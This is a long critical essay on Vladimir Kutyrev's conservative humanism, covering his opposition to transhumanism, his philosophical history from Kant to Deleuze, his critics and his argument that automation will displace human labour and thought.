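# Vladimir Kutyrev's conservative humanism and his critique of the posthuman technosphere

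## Kutyrev's starting point: natural and artificial worlds, 1990s to early 2000s

Vladimir Kutyrev, a Russian philosopher of technology and culture, argued that the artificial environment people built as a tool now leaves less and less room for living things, including people. He considered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, including ageing and death, a flattering name for this displacement. Against it, he defended ordinary human beings, embodied and mortal, and argued that they have a right to stay as they are. His argument began in the 1990s as a contrast between the natural and artificial worlds.

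### Career and names

Kutyrev spent most of his working life in Nizhny Novgorod, an industrial city on the Volga. *Восстание техноидов* ("The Uprising of the Technoids"; Kutyrev and Nilogov, 2015), a long interview with a biographical note, lists his posts. From 1975 he taught in Kostroma, in a department of philosophy and "scientific communism", the compulsory Soviet course in Marxist political doctrine. In 1979 he moved to the Higher Party School in Gorky, as Nizhny Novgorod was then called, and in 1991 to the city's academy of architecture and construction. In 2003 he became a professor in the department of history, methodology and philosophy of science at Lobachevsky University.

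Some colleagues have held this background against him. In *Тяжба между бытием и ничто* ("The Lawsuit between Being and Nothing"), the sympathetic Moscow reviewer Pavel Gurevich (2018) lists "Marxist schooling" alongside hopeless provincialism among the labels that eminent philosophers apply to Kutyrev. Kutyrev did not hide the debt. In the interview he remarks that the fashionable idea that society shapes knowledge was always the core of Marxism, and he applies it to cosmology: people who worked with machinery saw a clockwork universe, people who exploded atomic bombs saw a Big Bang, and people with computers now see a universal computer. This is very rough history of science, but it explains how he reads his opponents. He looks for the source of an idea in how people live and produce, so he treats transhumanism mainly as a symptom of a changed environment and expects refutation alone to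 achieve little.

Gurevich counts almost twenty books by Kutyrev on the same theme. Three of them share the subtitle "the struggle of worlds" (борьба миров): *The Natural and the Artificial* (1994), *Culture and Technology* (2001) and *The Human and the Other* (2009). Between the first title and the last, the threatened party changes from nature to the human being, and the opponent changes from the artificial to the Other (Иное), Kutyrev's term for whatever is replacing human reality. Kutyrev repeated himself a good deal. Gurevich found the same warning, that we shall be gone and not even know it, eight times in a single volume.

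Kutyrev used several names for his position. In the opening pages of *Последнее целование* ("The Last Kiss"), Kutyrev (2015) calls it conservatism, traditionalism and, in English, "Controlled development". In the interview with Nilogov, he calls it a "philosophy of resistance". Gurevich reports that Kutyrev calls himself an anthropoconservative, and Timoshhuk (2019) uses that label in the title of a review, *An Anthropo-Conservative or Philosophy for People*. Anthropoconservatism (антропоконсерватизм) means keeping the human being in its present embodied and spiritual identity. "Conservative humanism" is a fair description of this position, since Kutyrev places conservatives and humanists in one camp, as defenders of nature and of human nature.

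In his chapter for Gurevich, Kačerauskas and colleagues (2012), *Спектр антропологических учений* ("The Spectrum of Anthropological Doctrines"), Kutyrev defines conservatism as an attitude to development in which things change but keep a dynamic equilibrium, and so continue to exist as the things they are. He calls the opposite attitude novationism (новационизм), under which each thing exists to give way to something newer, which will give way too. On his account, a tradition can accept changes that strengthen it and must resist those that undermine it. This test is usable for extreme cases, but it settles little about a pacemaker or a gene therapy, because the dispute is over whether these strengthen or undermine the tradition.

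His conservatism also extends well beyond machines. He told Nilogov that feminism and homosexuality show the human species losing its will to continue. He supports this claim with an argument about the old division of labour between the sexes but offers no data. His argument about artificial environments does not depend on this claim.

### Cosmism, the noosphere and 2045

The hopes that Kutyrev opposed have a long Russian history. Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, taught that humanity's common task was to defeat death through science and physically resurrect all its ancestors. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the schoolteacher who worked out the theory of rocket flight, expected people to settle space and change their bodily form there. Historians count both men among the Russian cosmists.

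The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) is usually on the list too. He described the biosphere, the layer of the planet that living things have shaped, and thought it was passing into a "noosphere", a stage at which scientific thought and human labour become a geological force. He also hoped that people would one day become autotrophic, making their own food as plants do, without consuming other organisms. Late Soviet writers on the environment used the word "noosphere" to express the hope that, after industry had damaged the planet, people would learn to govern it by reason.

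Organised transhumanism appeared in Russia in the early 2000s. Its best-known venture was the 2045 Initiative, which the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011. It planned to develop first a robotic body controlled by a person's brain, then a robotic body containing the brain, then an artificial brain to which the personality would move, and by 2045 a holographic body. Academic philosophers joined the discussion. Gurevich (2015), in *Приключения человеческой протоплазмы* ("The Adventures of Human Protoplasm"), quotes the proceedings of an April 2013 conference in Belgorod, in which the philosopher David Dubrovsky wrote that the consciousness of a "neo-humanity" would have existential meanings that we, with our biologically conditioned minds, can hardly imagine. Gurevich replied that human consciousness already rests on much besides biology, including all of historical experience, and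 that nobody had shown why moving it to another carrier would cure people of greed or aggression.

Academic posthumanists such as Donna Haraway, Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti question the idea that the human being is the measure and master of everything around it. Unlike transhumanists, they generally do not propose to replace anyone's body. Kutyrev drew a similar distinction. In his chapter for Gurevich and colleagues, he wrote that the structuralists and postmodernists who announced the "death of man" dissolved the author and the subject in language but did not threaten living people. Transhumanists, he argued, want to eliminate actual people or change them beyond recognition, and he coined the word "transhomonism" for this. But he also thought that postmodernism gave ideological expression to the process that transhumanists mean to carry out.

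### Two worlds

The introduction to the interview with Kutyrev and Nilogov states the thesis most briefly. It holds that the general cause of humanity's global crisis is the sharpening contradiction between the natural and the artificial, and the formation on Earth of a "posthuman" reality. Whether the crisis becomes a catastrophe depends on people's ability to hold back the expansion of technology and keep a niche for natural existence.

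Kutyrev uses "struggle" to mean that two environments compete for the same niche, much as two species might. The natural environment, which arose by itself and suits living bodies, competes with an artificial one that people made and that suits machines. This competition doesn't require intent. In a passage from *The Last Kiss* that Gurevich quotes, Kutyrev attributes the erosion of life to the growth of "abiotic tendencies" in civilisation, meaning conditions that living things did not produce and do not need, rather than to anybody's ill will.

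His objection to the noosphere follows from this picture. The word means a sphere of reason, but governing a planet by reason requires instruments (power stations, sensors, networks, synthetic materials) that take up space and set conditions of their own. As Gurevich summarises him, the noosphere as a reality is an artificial, technogenic environment that crowds and suppresses the area of biological existence. In practice, then, people would get a technosphere, the whole artificial environment of machines, networks and technical systems in which they live. Kutyrev sometimes combined the two words as "nootechnosphere".

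The autotrophic human was his favourite test case. In the 2012 chapter, he argues that if people could feed on sunlight and the Earth's electrochemical energy, they would need no mouth or belly, and he points out that *живот*, the Russian for belly, is also an old word for life. Their other organs would go too. He asks, "A human without a body – is it a human?" He says that such a creature could be left to guesswork before computers, but that self-powered machines with silicon intelligence are now all around us and fit Vernadsky's description better than any protein-based organism could. In his view, to go on talking about autotrophic people is to avoid the real question of how people are to live beside these machines. This is unfair to Vernadsky, who was thinking more of synthetic food than of people without stomachs. The argument has more force against Tsiolkovsky, who did imagine beings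 that live on sunlight.

An obvious difficulty is that people have always lived among artefacts. Ploughed fields and village churches are artificial too. If the artificial world is the enemy, the struggle began with the first stone axe, and humans are on the wrong side because they make the artefacts.

Kutyrev answers this in his later books, changing the thesis somewhat. In a passage that Gurevich quotes, he wrote that people altered and extended their surroundings for thousands of years yet continued to live in an environment they could see, hear and touch. He puts the high point of that development at the end of the nineteenth century, or at the latest in the 1930s. Technologies then emerged that work at scales, speeds and temperatures where no human body can function. People act in such an environment but cannot live in it, so they shield themselves from it and send devices in their place.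 In *The Last Kiss*, Kutyrev suggests that this break may be more radical than the shift from gathering food to farming it.

The important distinction is therefore between things on the human scale and things outside it, which is different from the distinction between natural and artificial. People don't perceive bacteria or X-rays from the stars, though both are natural, but they can hear a steam engine, which is as artificial as a microchip. The revised contrast is better because it explains why Kutyrev can be at ease with so much old technology. It also weakens the claim that the natural and artificial worlds have been in conflict from the start.

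Gurevich also objects that discovering quantum phenomena or distant galaxies does not by itself remove people from the universe. He thinks the effect depends on whether people apply human measures to the new picture or reshape human beings to fit it. Kutyrev had told Nilogov nearly the same thing, that salvation lies in bringing every world and dimension back to human measure. But Gurevich attributes the problem to how philosophers interpret the new knowledge. Kutyrev thinks the spontaneous growth of science-based technology is an objective process that would go on wearing people down even if philosophers interpreted it perfectly.

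### From the environment to the human being

Kutyrev's position is close to ordinary environmentalism, but he also counts people's own bodies as part of nature. In his view, technology puts pressure on both the natural world around people and their bodies, causing the ecological crisis in the first case and what he calls the anthropological crisis in the second.

In Kutyrev's account, people surround themselves with conditions that do not match their bodies and, later, their minds. Machines take over the tasks that these conditions impose. The organs and skills that used to do the work lose their purpose, and people come to regard them as defects. Redesigning human beings to suit their surroundings then seems reasonable, although an ecologist would normally ask for the surroundings to suit the human beings. In *The Last Kiss* he asks, "Why does a submarine need the sensations of a whale?"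 Sensations are useful to a whale but surplus if the submarine is the standard, and by the same reasoning human feelings are surplus in a world that runs on data.

A technosphere could therefore stop polluting, stabilise the climate and even set aside large nature reserves, and still leave its inhabitants with nothing to do that a device would not do better. Kutyrev differs here from most green thought, and also from the defenders of the noosphere, who could fairly say that good management would meet the ecological objection, though it would not meet his. The last step of his argument is weak. The fact that people can redesign themselves to suit their machines does not show that they will, and engineers have also long fitted machines to human hands and eyes.

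Kutyrev admitted that the outcome was open, at least when he was making proposals. "Controlled development" meant that every technology park should have a humanities centre to screen innovations before they were introduced and judge them by their full and most distant consequences instead of their profit. Scientists could theorise freely, and society could pay them as it pays artists, provided their results were not automatically put into use. He also appealed to coevolution, the development of people and technology side by side, which he later worked into a fuller proposal.

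### The case against immortality

Kutyrev opposed the 2045 programme, which openly stated what he had already been attributing to the whole civilisation. He told Nilogov that it was the first stage in turning people into material for technical evolution. Elsewhere he was much ruder, writing of suicide, zombies and euthanasia. He sets out the argument behind this abuse in his chapter for Gurevich and colleagues.

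Kutyrev argues that life continues through death, since a species lasts by replacing its individuals. Even if immortality were possible, a mind in a network would need no food or air and have no children, so it would have no use for the desires and fears that go with them. Transhumanists reply that it would remember them, but Kutyrev asks why it would, and for how long, if nothing in its existence gave it a motive. The new being would also keep improving at the pace of its hardware, with the model of 2045 followed by those of 2070 and 2100, and would never reach a final form. Whatever eventually survived would not be the person who had chosen immortality. In the interview, he argues from logic that a thing persists through change as long as A = A, and that when A has become B or C, people should stop telling themselves it is the same.

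Kutyrev's argument is a serious objection to holograms and uploaded minds, because the programme offered survival to particular people and he asks what exactly would survive. It has almost no force against a drug that added twenty healthy years, since the body and its motives would still be there. He tends to blur this difference, and one list in the chapter groups ceramic skeletons and brain implants with conception in a test tube, which by 2012 had already produced millions of ordinary children.

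His argument also has a gap. He shows that an uploaded mind would not need human feelings, and concludes that it would lose them. Yet a few pages later he defends people's right to a "useless" existence in a mechanised world, and observes that a cat goes on catching mice after the invention of the mousetrap. If living creatures can keep what they no longer need, he should explain why an artificial mind could not.

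The programme also lost him some goodwill among colleagues. Nilogov pointed out that respected scholars had attended its recent conferences, including Vyacheslav Stepin, a leading philosopher of science, and the bioethicist Boris Yudin. "Where else can they go?" Kutyrev answered. He said that the Institute of Philosophy belongs to the Academy of Sciences, the world is in a technology race, and official philosophers have to go along with it. He included himself, saying that he discouraged his own doctoral students from thinking too deeply about science-based technology, because taking a stand on principle at state level is different from writing a critical article. Gurevich, who agreed with him about transhumanism and worked at the same institute as the men Kutyrev had accused, called this outright slander. He wrote that nobody there had to follow any official line and that attending a conference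 is not ideological fraud. Kutyrev had produced no evidence about what either man believed.

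## Why he blamed modern philosophy: the books of 2006 to 2018

Although Kutyrev traced ideas back to the way people live and work, he still blamed modern philosophy. In *Being or Nothing* (2010), *Time of Mortido* (2012), *The Last Kiss* (2015) and *The Owl of Minerva Flies at Dusk* (2018), he argued that European philosophers had stopped treating bodies and things as basic long before machines began to push people aside, and that engineers later built the kind of world these philosophers had described.

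In the introduction to *The Last Kiss* he reconciles this with his Marxist training. Marx thought that capitalism had reshaped Christianity into Protestantism, and Max Weber thought that the Protestant spirit had shaped capitalism. Kutyrev thinks the influence runs both ways, so an author may start with whichever side suits the subject. He starts with the history of thought and fits events around the ideas. This is a fair way to organise a book, but it assumes that the ideas mattered, so it can't be evidence that they did.

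### From things to information

Kutyrev's account begins with classical metaphysics, the study of what exists. Its schools disagreed about whether nature, God, matter or ideas came first, but they all assumed that the world existed before anyone thought about it. Kutyrev read even Plato's Forms as patterns for earthly things.

Kutyrev places the break at Immanuel Kant. Martin Heidegger, from whom he takes the phrase "forgetting of being", had looked for it in ancient Greece, but Kutyrev says he starts later because the change is easier to see in Kant. Kant argued in the 1780s that people know things only as they appear, under forms such as space and time that the mind itself supplies, and cannot know the "thing in itself". For Kutyrev this amounts to giving up the world. If reason supplies the laws of nature, he argues, thought no longer depends on the one world that human bodies fit, and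 it can construct others. He pictures Kant's head as a spacecraft leaving the Earth, with Kant still looking back through the porthole. His example of a constructed world is the non-Euclidean geometry that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed in the 1820s.

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology, then did away with the thing in itself. He described consciousness as always directed at an object. Kutyrev concludes that this object no longer needs to exist independently, because it survives as a content of consciousness. Structuralists and their successors replaced consciousness with language and text. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze made difference more basic than identity, so that a thing became a crossing point of relations. Kutyrev remarks that people can touch a thing but can grasp a difference only in thought.

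The last step is computing. A bit records only a difference between two states, and Kutyrev sees it as Deleuze's difference in technical form. He rewrites Jacques Derrida's slogan about the text as "There is nothing outside of the bit". In a passage from the 2018 book that Gurevich quotes, he describes a dispute among philosophers some thirty years earlier over what has information. One side held that only human society, or at most living and self-governing systems, had it, and the other that all matter did. The second side won, and information, which had been understood as being about something, was soon treated as something that existed in its own right, a basic ingredient of reality alongside matter and energy.

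Kutyrev labels the stages by what scholars study. Gnoseology, the older Russian term for the theory of knowledge, is the study of how people know the world outside them. Epistemology, in his usage, studies knowledge as a reality of its own. "Cognitology" (когнитология) treats all reality as a kind of knowledge, which machines can process without anyone understanding it.

### The case against Kant and Husserl

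Gurevich shares Kutyrev's wish to restore metaphysics and his alarm about technology. But one section of his 2015 review is titled "Lawsuit against Kant and Husserl", and he compares Kutyrev's case against them with Karl Popper's search for totalitarianism in Plato. He asks whether philosophy would be richer if Kant had never lived. By 2018 he was calling some of Kutyrev's verdicts tendentious to the point of comedy. He wrote that Kant himself did not launch the modern world into its technical recklessness, and that critics should examine what later people made of an idea before condemning it.

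Filatov (2025), in *To the question of interpretation of F. Bacon's empiricism*, goes further and argues that Kant was an anthropoconservative himself. He examines the readings of Bacon and Kant that Kutyrev published in journal articles in 2020 and 2022. In these readings, Francis Bacon gives science its practical purpose, a paradise on Earth, and Kant's doctrine opens the way to virtual reality and space exploration. Filatov replies that Kant set limits to human reason and so cast doubt on Bacon's project. He argues that virtual reality came in spite of Kant, through followers who tried to refute the thing in itself. In his view, Hegel, if anyone, built a consistent philosophy of death, and Kutyrev also underrates Descartes, whose rationalism Filatov regards as the real ancestor of artificial intelligence.

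Filatov has the better argument about Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant confines knowledge to what the senses can supply, and in the book's best-known sentence he calls thoughts without content empty. Kutyrev notices that Kant came back to Earth, but he places the return in Kant's moral philosophy and treats it as a loss of courage. The geometry doesn't help Kutyrev either, because Kant took Euclid's geometry to be the form in which human beings must perceive space, and philosophers usually cite Lobachevsky's geometry as a difficulty for Kant.

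Husserl is a harder case for Kutyrev, because the term Kutyrev uses for what he defends, the lifeworld (жизненный мир, in German *Lebenswelt*), owes its place in philosophy to Husserl. It means the everyday world in which people live before any science describes it. Gurevich asks how the man who established this idea could have led the way to the destruction of the lifeworld itself. Kutyrev's explanation is that Husserl "broke" late in life, lost faith in strict science and turned to human concerns. But Husserl's late work, *The Crisis of European Sciences*, already describes how mathematical science, from Galileo on, covered over the lifeworld and came to be taken for the true reality. This is a large part of Kutyrev's own account, yet Husserl, who wrote it some eighty years earlier, is one of the philosophers he blames.

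A third reviewer, Volkov, who teaches at the Arzamas branch of Kutyrev's university, objects to the overall structure of Kutyrev's history. In *About the Philosophical Revolutions, Their Ideological Consequences*, he argues that the links between Kant's theory of knowledge, analytic philosophy and postmodernism are complex and particular to their time, and that no direct line connects them. He recommends an ideologically neutral history that studies past thinkers for their own sake. He also denies that Kantian and cognitive philosophy, as stages on the way to machine intelligence, are signs of the "death of man", and appeals to results in mathematical logic, semantics and the philosophy of language.

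Kutyrev partly concedes the point about the straight line. He writes that transcendental philosophy, postmodernism and computers did not come in that order but "rather the reverse". In his account, the philosophy was built backwards, by looking for foundations in the past and more often inventing them. He also mocks colleagues who will soon be calling Thales a constructivist, but then calls Kant the first cognitologist. Some of his links are only puns. He points out that Charles Babbage called his first calculating machine the difference engine, but Babbage meant the differences between successive numbers in a table.

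Kutyrev's one piece of countable evidence comes from two encyclopedias. The Soviet philosophical encyclopedia gave thirteen pages to idealism and nine to "the ideal", whereas its 2001 successor gave idealism one page and had no entry for "the ideal". Kutyrev infers that the virtual has replaced the ideal, and that materialism has fared even worse. Volkov answers that materialism survives in modern philosophy, though its scale, independence and influence have changed. The Soviet Union, which had an official philosophy, also collapsed between the two editions, and this is a simpler explanation for the page counts than Kant's influence.

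Kutyrev's list of culprits also changed. Timoshhuk (2020), in *Kutyrev's Philosophy of Sustainable Development*, reports on a later book in which the founders of the mathematical world are Galileo, Kant and Marx. In *The Last Kiss*, Kutyrev had still placed Marx with Hegel among those who stayed loyal to the real world. Only Kant appears every time. The genealogy is therefore poor history. It identifies a real shift in philosophy, from substances towards relations and structures, but it doesn't show that this shift produced the computer or that the computer needed it. The encyclopedia article from which Kutyrev takes his definition of cognitive science gives a different ancestry, through Alan Turing and George Boole to Thomas Hobbes, who died 45 years before Kant was born.

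### Being and Nothing

Soviet textbooks taught that philosophy had one basic question, whether matter or consciousness came first. Kutyrev kept the idea of a basic question but replaced matter and consciousness with Being (Бытие) and Nothing (Ничто).

Kutyrev uses "Being" to mean whatever exists in its own right and remains itself while it changes. For people, this is the world of bodies and things on a human scale. He uses "Nothing" in two senses. In the first, a philosophy begins from Nothing if it takes relations, differences or pure thought as primary and derives things from them. In the second, Nothing is what a thing can turn into. He gives the example of a river. If somebody washes a car in it, the water clears a few hundred metres downstream, but several tonnes of petrol would turn the river into something else, a pond or a swamp. Something would still be there, but for the river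 it would be nothing. Nothing in this sense is the Other, seen from the standpoint of whatever it replaces.

Kutyrev sides with Being and calls his position "phenomenological substantialism". It is substantialist because it holds that things come before their relations, and phenomenological because it concerns the world that appears to living people, with its colours and sounds. He takes this use of "phenomenological" from Heidegger and turns it against Husserl. Timoshhuk (2020), in *V. A. Kutyrev's Phenomenological Substantialism Program*, treats one of the late monographs as the position's manifesto. In *The Last Kiss* Kutyrev argues for much the same view under the name "phenomenological realism". He says existence needs no proof, since anyone who asks how being is possible already exists, and so does the question.

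Kutyrev's position does not treat people and things as equals. Tarasov (2024), in *Vladimir Alexandrovich Kutyrev and Bruno Latour*, contrasts it with the work of the French sociologist Latour, who described people, tools and microbes as equal participants in networks. Kutyrev saw this equal treatment as a symptom. In his 2018 book he complained that nowadays trees, stones, animals and artefacts all think, "anything but the head".

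Kutyrev admits that neither starting point has a proof. He calls Being and Nothing postulates, "two dogmatisms", and recommends Being because it can serve human survival. That reason is practical and doesn't settle what his thesis claims. He may mean that people can live only in a world of things on their own scale, which is compatible with the view of physicists who describe particles as bundles of relations. But if he means that reality consists of such things, he needs an argument against those physicists and doesn't give one. His vocabulary is also easy to extend to politics. According to Timoshhuk's *Contra Complexiones. Volga Philosopher's Message to the Russian People*, Kutyrev hoped that Russia would become the backbone of Being, though his metaphysics gives no support for this hope.

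### Man as a tradition

The title of *The Last Kiss* comes from the Orthodox funeral service, in which mourners are called to kiss the dead. The cover combines a detail of Raphael's *Entombment* with one from a fresco of the kiss of Judas, so the kiss is both a farewell and a betrayal.

Michel Foucault had predicted that "man", as an object of knowledge, would vanish like a drawing in the sand. Kutyrev answers that the death has not taken place, but that man has become a tradition. He means first that human beings still exist although new developments around them no longer require them to. He hears this in the phrase "traditional sex", which nobody needed while there was no other way to make a child. (Nobody spoke of acoustic guitars before there were electric ones.)

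Tradition also has a second, more dignified sense in the book. It is whatever stays constant in a thing while the thing changes, as a genome does in a living body. A squeezed tennis ball springs back, but if it is squeezed too hard, only a scrap of rubber is left. Kutyrev's case depends on this second sense, in which man has an identity to keep, and not on the first, in which he is a leftover. The ball example shows that there is a breaking point, but not where it lies for a human being.

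In his 2015 dialogue with Nilogov, Kutyrev replied sharply to those who deny human nature on the grounds that people have always changed. Everything else has changed too, he argued, so by the same reasoning mould and robots have no nature either. A world without identities would also have no differences, because differences need distinct things to lie between. This argument counters a complete denial of human nature, but it does not establish which traits belong to it. He also drew hope from biology, where old species have lived beside newer ones for millions of years, although most species that ever existed have died out.

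The period in which man becomes a tradition is the "transmodern" age. Kutyrev tells its prehistory as a gradual narrowing of the mind:

| Age | What people chiefly are | How they think |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern | Souls | In myth and poetry, with feeling and faith |
| Modern | Persons and subjects | Consciously, in words |
| Postmodern | Actors | Efficiently, asking how and no longer why |
| Transmodern | Agents of networks | By calculation |

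He calls the people of the third row weak zombies and those of the fourth strong zombies, after the philosophical thought experiment about a creature that behaves like a person but has no inner life. He uses the insults to distinguish specialists who decline to think about consequences from those who have lost the ability. The prefix "trans" means "across", and he says that progress now steps across the human being. By then the Other has a definite form, Technos (Технос), the technical order that succeeds human society and follows its own laws. He refuses to argue about where "post" ends and "trans" begins, and says that the meaning depends on context, which makes the scheme convenient to use but almost impossible to test.

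### Mortido

Psychoanalysts coined "mortido" as the counterpart to "libido", meaning the drive towards death. Kutyrev applied the word to a whole civilisation in the title of his 2012 book. The book's publication led to a series of conversations with Nilogov. The journal *Philosophy and Culture* retracted one of them, *Pro et contra инновационизма* ("Pro et Contra of Innovationism"), in October 2020 because much of it duplicated a text in another journal, so it no longer counts as a separate source.

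In *The Last Kiss* Kutyrev presents his diagnosis as a continuation of Nietzsche's. Nietzsche saw decadence, a weakening of the will to live, in the values of his time, and Kutyrev thinks that a will to die has now replaced the will to live. The signs he cites include shrinking populations in rich countries, campaigns for a childless life, the popularity of zombies, the repeated setting of new dates for the end of the world, and the offer of immortality on silicon. He writes that man was a sadist towards nature and has become a masochist towards technology.

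A death drive could explain these things only if there were separate evidence for it, and Kutyrev offers none. Contraception, education and the cost of housing can all lower the birth rate among people who are fond of life. The immortalists plainly want to go on living. Kutyrev can count them as suicides only by adding his own argument that whatever survived would not be them, which concerns the result rather than what they want.

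The same book contains a better explanation. Kutyrev says that everyone except Satanists serves the good. Inventors see today's benefit and don't ask who will suffer for it later, and technical systems have grown so complex that people get results they didn't intend. Good intentions and short-sightedness are then enough to explain the trend, without a drive like mortido. The term describes the trend and fits the few writers who openly welcome the end of humanity, but it does not explain why anyone else goes along with them.

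### Whether the warning needs the history

Two of Kutyrev's critics separate his warning about the technosphere from his account of its philosophical origins. Gurevich rejects his accusations against Kant but shares his alarm. Filatov rejects his reading of Kant but still presents anthropoconservatism as a strategy that a free person may choose over a Nietzschean one that values development above existence. Kutyrev's argument about artificial environments does not depend on Kant having influenced engineers.

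The history might explain the philosophers' silence. Scholars who have learned to describe a person as a text, an agent or a bundle of information may well see little to mourn when a machine takes the person's place. That is a claim about one profession, and a survey of what its members teach and publish would test it better than a history of philosophy from Kant to Deleuze.

Kutyrev's warning does need philosophy at one point, though. People who think a person is a pattern of relations can believe that someone survives as an uploaded mind, but people who think a person is a living body cannot. Kutyrev's claim that things come before relations bears directly on this disagreement, regardless of who first denied it. He needed to argue for that claim, but he spent most of his effort attacking its opponents.

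## How machines would replace people: the argument of 2017 and 2021

Kutyrev also described the displacement without relying on the history of philosophy. In *Отдадим труд машинам* ("Let Us Give Labour to the Machines"), an article in the journal *Chelovek* ("The Human Being"), Kutyrev (2017) asks what would become of people if machines did all the work. In 2021 he added an argument about how constant connection to a network affects the mind.

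### From labour to a dead planet

Russian economists divide industrial history into "technological orders", each with its own leading technologies, and by 2017 scientists and businesspeople were calling for a move to the sixth. Kutyrev took their promise literally. He quotes the British journalist Paul Mason, who hoped that new technology would remove the need for work and bring abundance, and complains that the only worry anyone raised was a shortage of jobs. He had heard of no conference where people argued about how human beings would live without work. His own answer has seven steps:

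1. Labour made the human being. Working together and with tools shaped the human body, consciousness and culture.
2. Automation removes the need for physical work.
3. It then removes the need for mental work, including management, the setting of goals and creative work, since a computer can run through millions of variants and pick the best.
4. People who no longer have to provide for themselves live as consumers, without purposes of their own.
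5. Consumption extends to people themselves. They stop directing production and become one of its inputs, "human capital" in economic terms and a "human factor" in technical ones.
6. They merge with technical systems, first at work and then at home.
7. The living Earth becomes a dead planet, without people or other living things.

The conference version of Kutyrev's article makes the same argument more briefly. In both texts he calls the idle consumers parasites and parodies the Soviet promise of a bright future as a "bright parasitic future". The insult rests on his claim that people set themselves goals because they have to.

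### Labour and human nature

The Marxist idea that labour turned apes into humans comes from an 1876 essay by Friedrich Engels. Kutyrev says there is no more convincing theory, but the only alternatives he mentions are divine creation and a hypothesis about apes that ate hallucinogenic mushrooms. Anthropologists have better theories, and some think the main role was played by cooking, which freed energy for a larger brain. Others think it was played by shared childcare, which favoured those who could read other people's intentions.

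Even if Engels was right, how a species arose does not determine what its members need now. Tough food shaped the jaws of early humans, but people who eat only soft food are still human. Slave owners, heirs and pensioners have lived without needing to work and still had purposes. Kutyrev could answer that other people were working on their behalf, and that he is writing about the whole species, *Homo Genus* in his Latin. That is a fair answer, but since no entire society has ever lived without work, he also has no historical case to support his prediction.

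He insists that artificial intelligence will replace human thought, not just supplement it. His evidence in 2017 was thin: a journalist's report on a Russian neurocybernetics conference, with the remark that the computer can do the thinking because it is made of iron. Better evidence has appeared since. Programmers now leave much of their coding to AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step supervision. But people still decide what the work is for. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the share is probably higher now. Kutyrev's forecast that machines would also set the goals goes well beyond this.

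### A life without necessary work

Kutyrev argues that a person who does not need to earn a living cannot create anything, and that play only simulates creative work. The philosopher John Danaher defends the opposite view in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), whose four main propositions he lists in *Automation and Utopia is now available*. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. But he thinks automating the rest of life threatens human flourishing, because it undermines achievement, distracts and manipulates people, and makes the world harder to understand. He considers two remedies, turning people into cyborgs and withdrawing into virtual worlds, and prefers the second.

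In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, Danaher bases his case on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A swimmer in a hundred-metre race, for example, could go faster with flippers or a motor but agrees not to use them. Although the obstacle is unnecessary, the swimmer's skill, effort and friendships are real. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, concludes that a life of games would allow a valuable form of human flourishing.

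Chess is a counterexample to the claim that purposes come only from necessity. Computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, yet people still study the game for years with no practical need to. Kutyrev had already given another counterexample in 2012, the cat that still catches mice after the invention of the mousetrap.

Whether games could fill a whole life is less clear. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that computer games might occupy a "useless class" of people whom automation had left without jobs. He pointed to the cockfights of Bali, where players staked so much money and status on a game that it became a serious part of life. Danaher replies in the IEET essay that such players also had jobs, families and other projects, and he finds it hard to say what would happen if games made up most or all of life. Kutyrev quotes a very similar line about computer games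 from a Russian blog and dismisses it as the ideology of computer addicts, though he could have made Danaher's point instead.

Kutyrev could also have argued from the social value of work. In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty says that people need work partly because it binds communities together. If he is right, people without work risk isolation, and a society that wanted to end work would have to find other ways for them to depend on one another. This supports Kutyrev's worry without relying on his theory of human origins, but people might repair the loss of community, whereas Kutyrev predicts degeneration.

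### From consumers to raw material

Kutyrev's move from idle consumers to "human capital" is hard to follow, because if machines can do everything, employers have no use for people as an input. He partly sees this, since he says that production still needs people "at least for now". But then people would be human capital before full automation and idle consumers after it, which reverses his order. The phrase itself is weak evidence, because economists use "human capital" for the knowledge and skills that make people productive, and having skills doesn't turn people into material.

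A better example than Kutyrev's is that companies record what people write, watch and buy, and use the records to aim advertising and train AI systems. People therefore supply raw material as they consume. This gives the companies some power over people, but it doesn't join anyone's body to a machine.

Kutyrev relies mainly on a 2016 article by the economist S. A. Dyatlov for the merger. Dyatlov predicted global networks that would link brains and computers through "non-verbal communication". Kutyrev replies with a pun, saying that communication (коммуникация) gives way to commutation (коммутация), the switching of circuits. He is right to find the prospect alarming, but one economist's enthusiasm is poor evidence that civilisation is heading that way.

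Merging with machines may also be an alternative to idleness rather than a result of it. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Danaher rejects the cyborg option because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still demand a life of work. Someone who accepts an implant to keep up with machines is trying to stay useful. Kutyrev himself remarks that labour might survive as endless self-modification, with each new version of a person bringing new needs for technology to satisfy, but he doesn't notice that such people would not be idle.

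The loss of work does not determine what happens to the rest of life on Earth, because people could preserve forests or cut them down whether or not they worked. To conclude that the planet would be dead, Kutyrev has to bring back the claim from his earlier books that the artificial environment crowds out the natural one.

### Extended consciousness

Kutyrev and Reznik (2021), in *Человек-PRO. Версии «расширенного» человека* ("Human-PRO: Versions of the 'Extended' Human"), disagree about whether technology could enlarge the mind while leaving the body as it is. Yuri Reznik, a philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, hoped that it could. Kutyrev answered that the enlargement hides a loss. A person with a network connection can use more knowledge than the most learned scholar while holding none of it. He compares this to lifting many tonnes by pressing a button, which does not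 strengthen the arms. On his view, people can think and create for themselves only by straining their memory and attention, and connected people stop making that effort. Like a virus, which is lifeless outside its host, they lose knowledge, memory and will without the machine.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to write a booking system for a clinic. The agent finishes in an afternoon what would have taken her a month, and it explains any part she asks about. Then one morning she loses her connection to the agent, and the system gives two patients the same appointment. She never knew how the system stores bookings. She finds a line that looks wrong but can't tell whether changing it would break something else.

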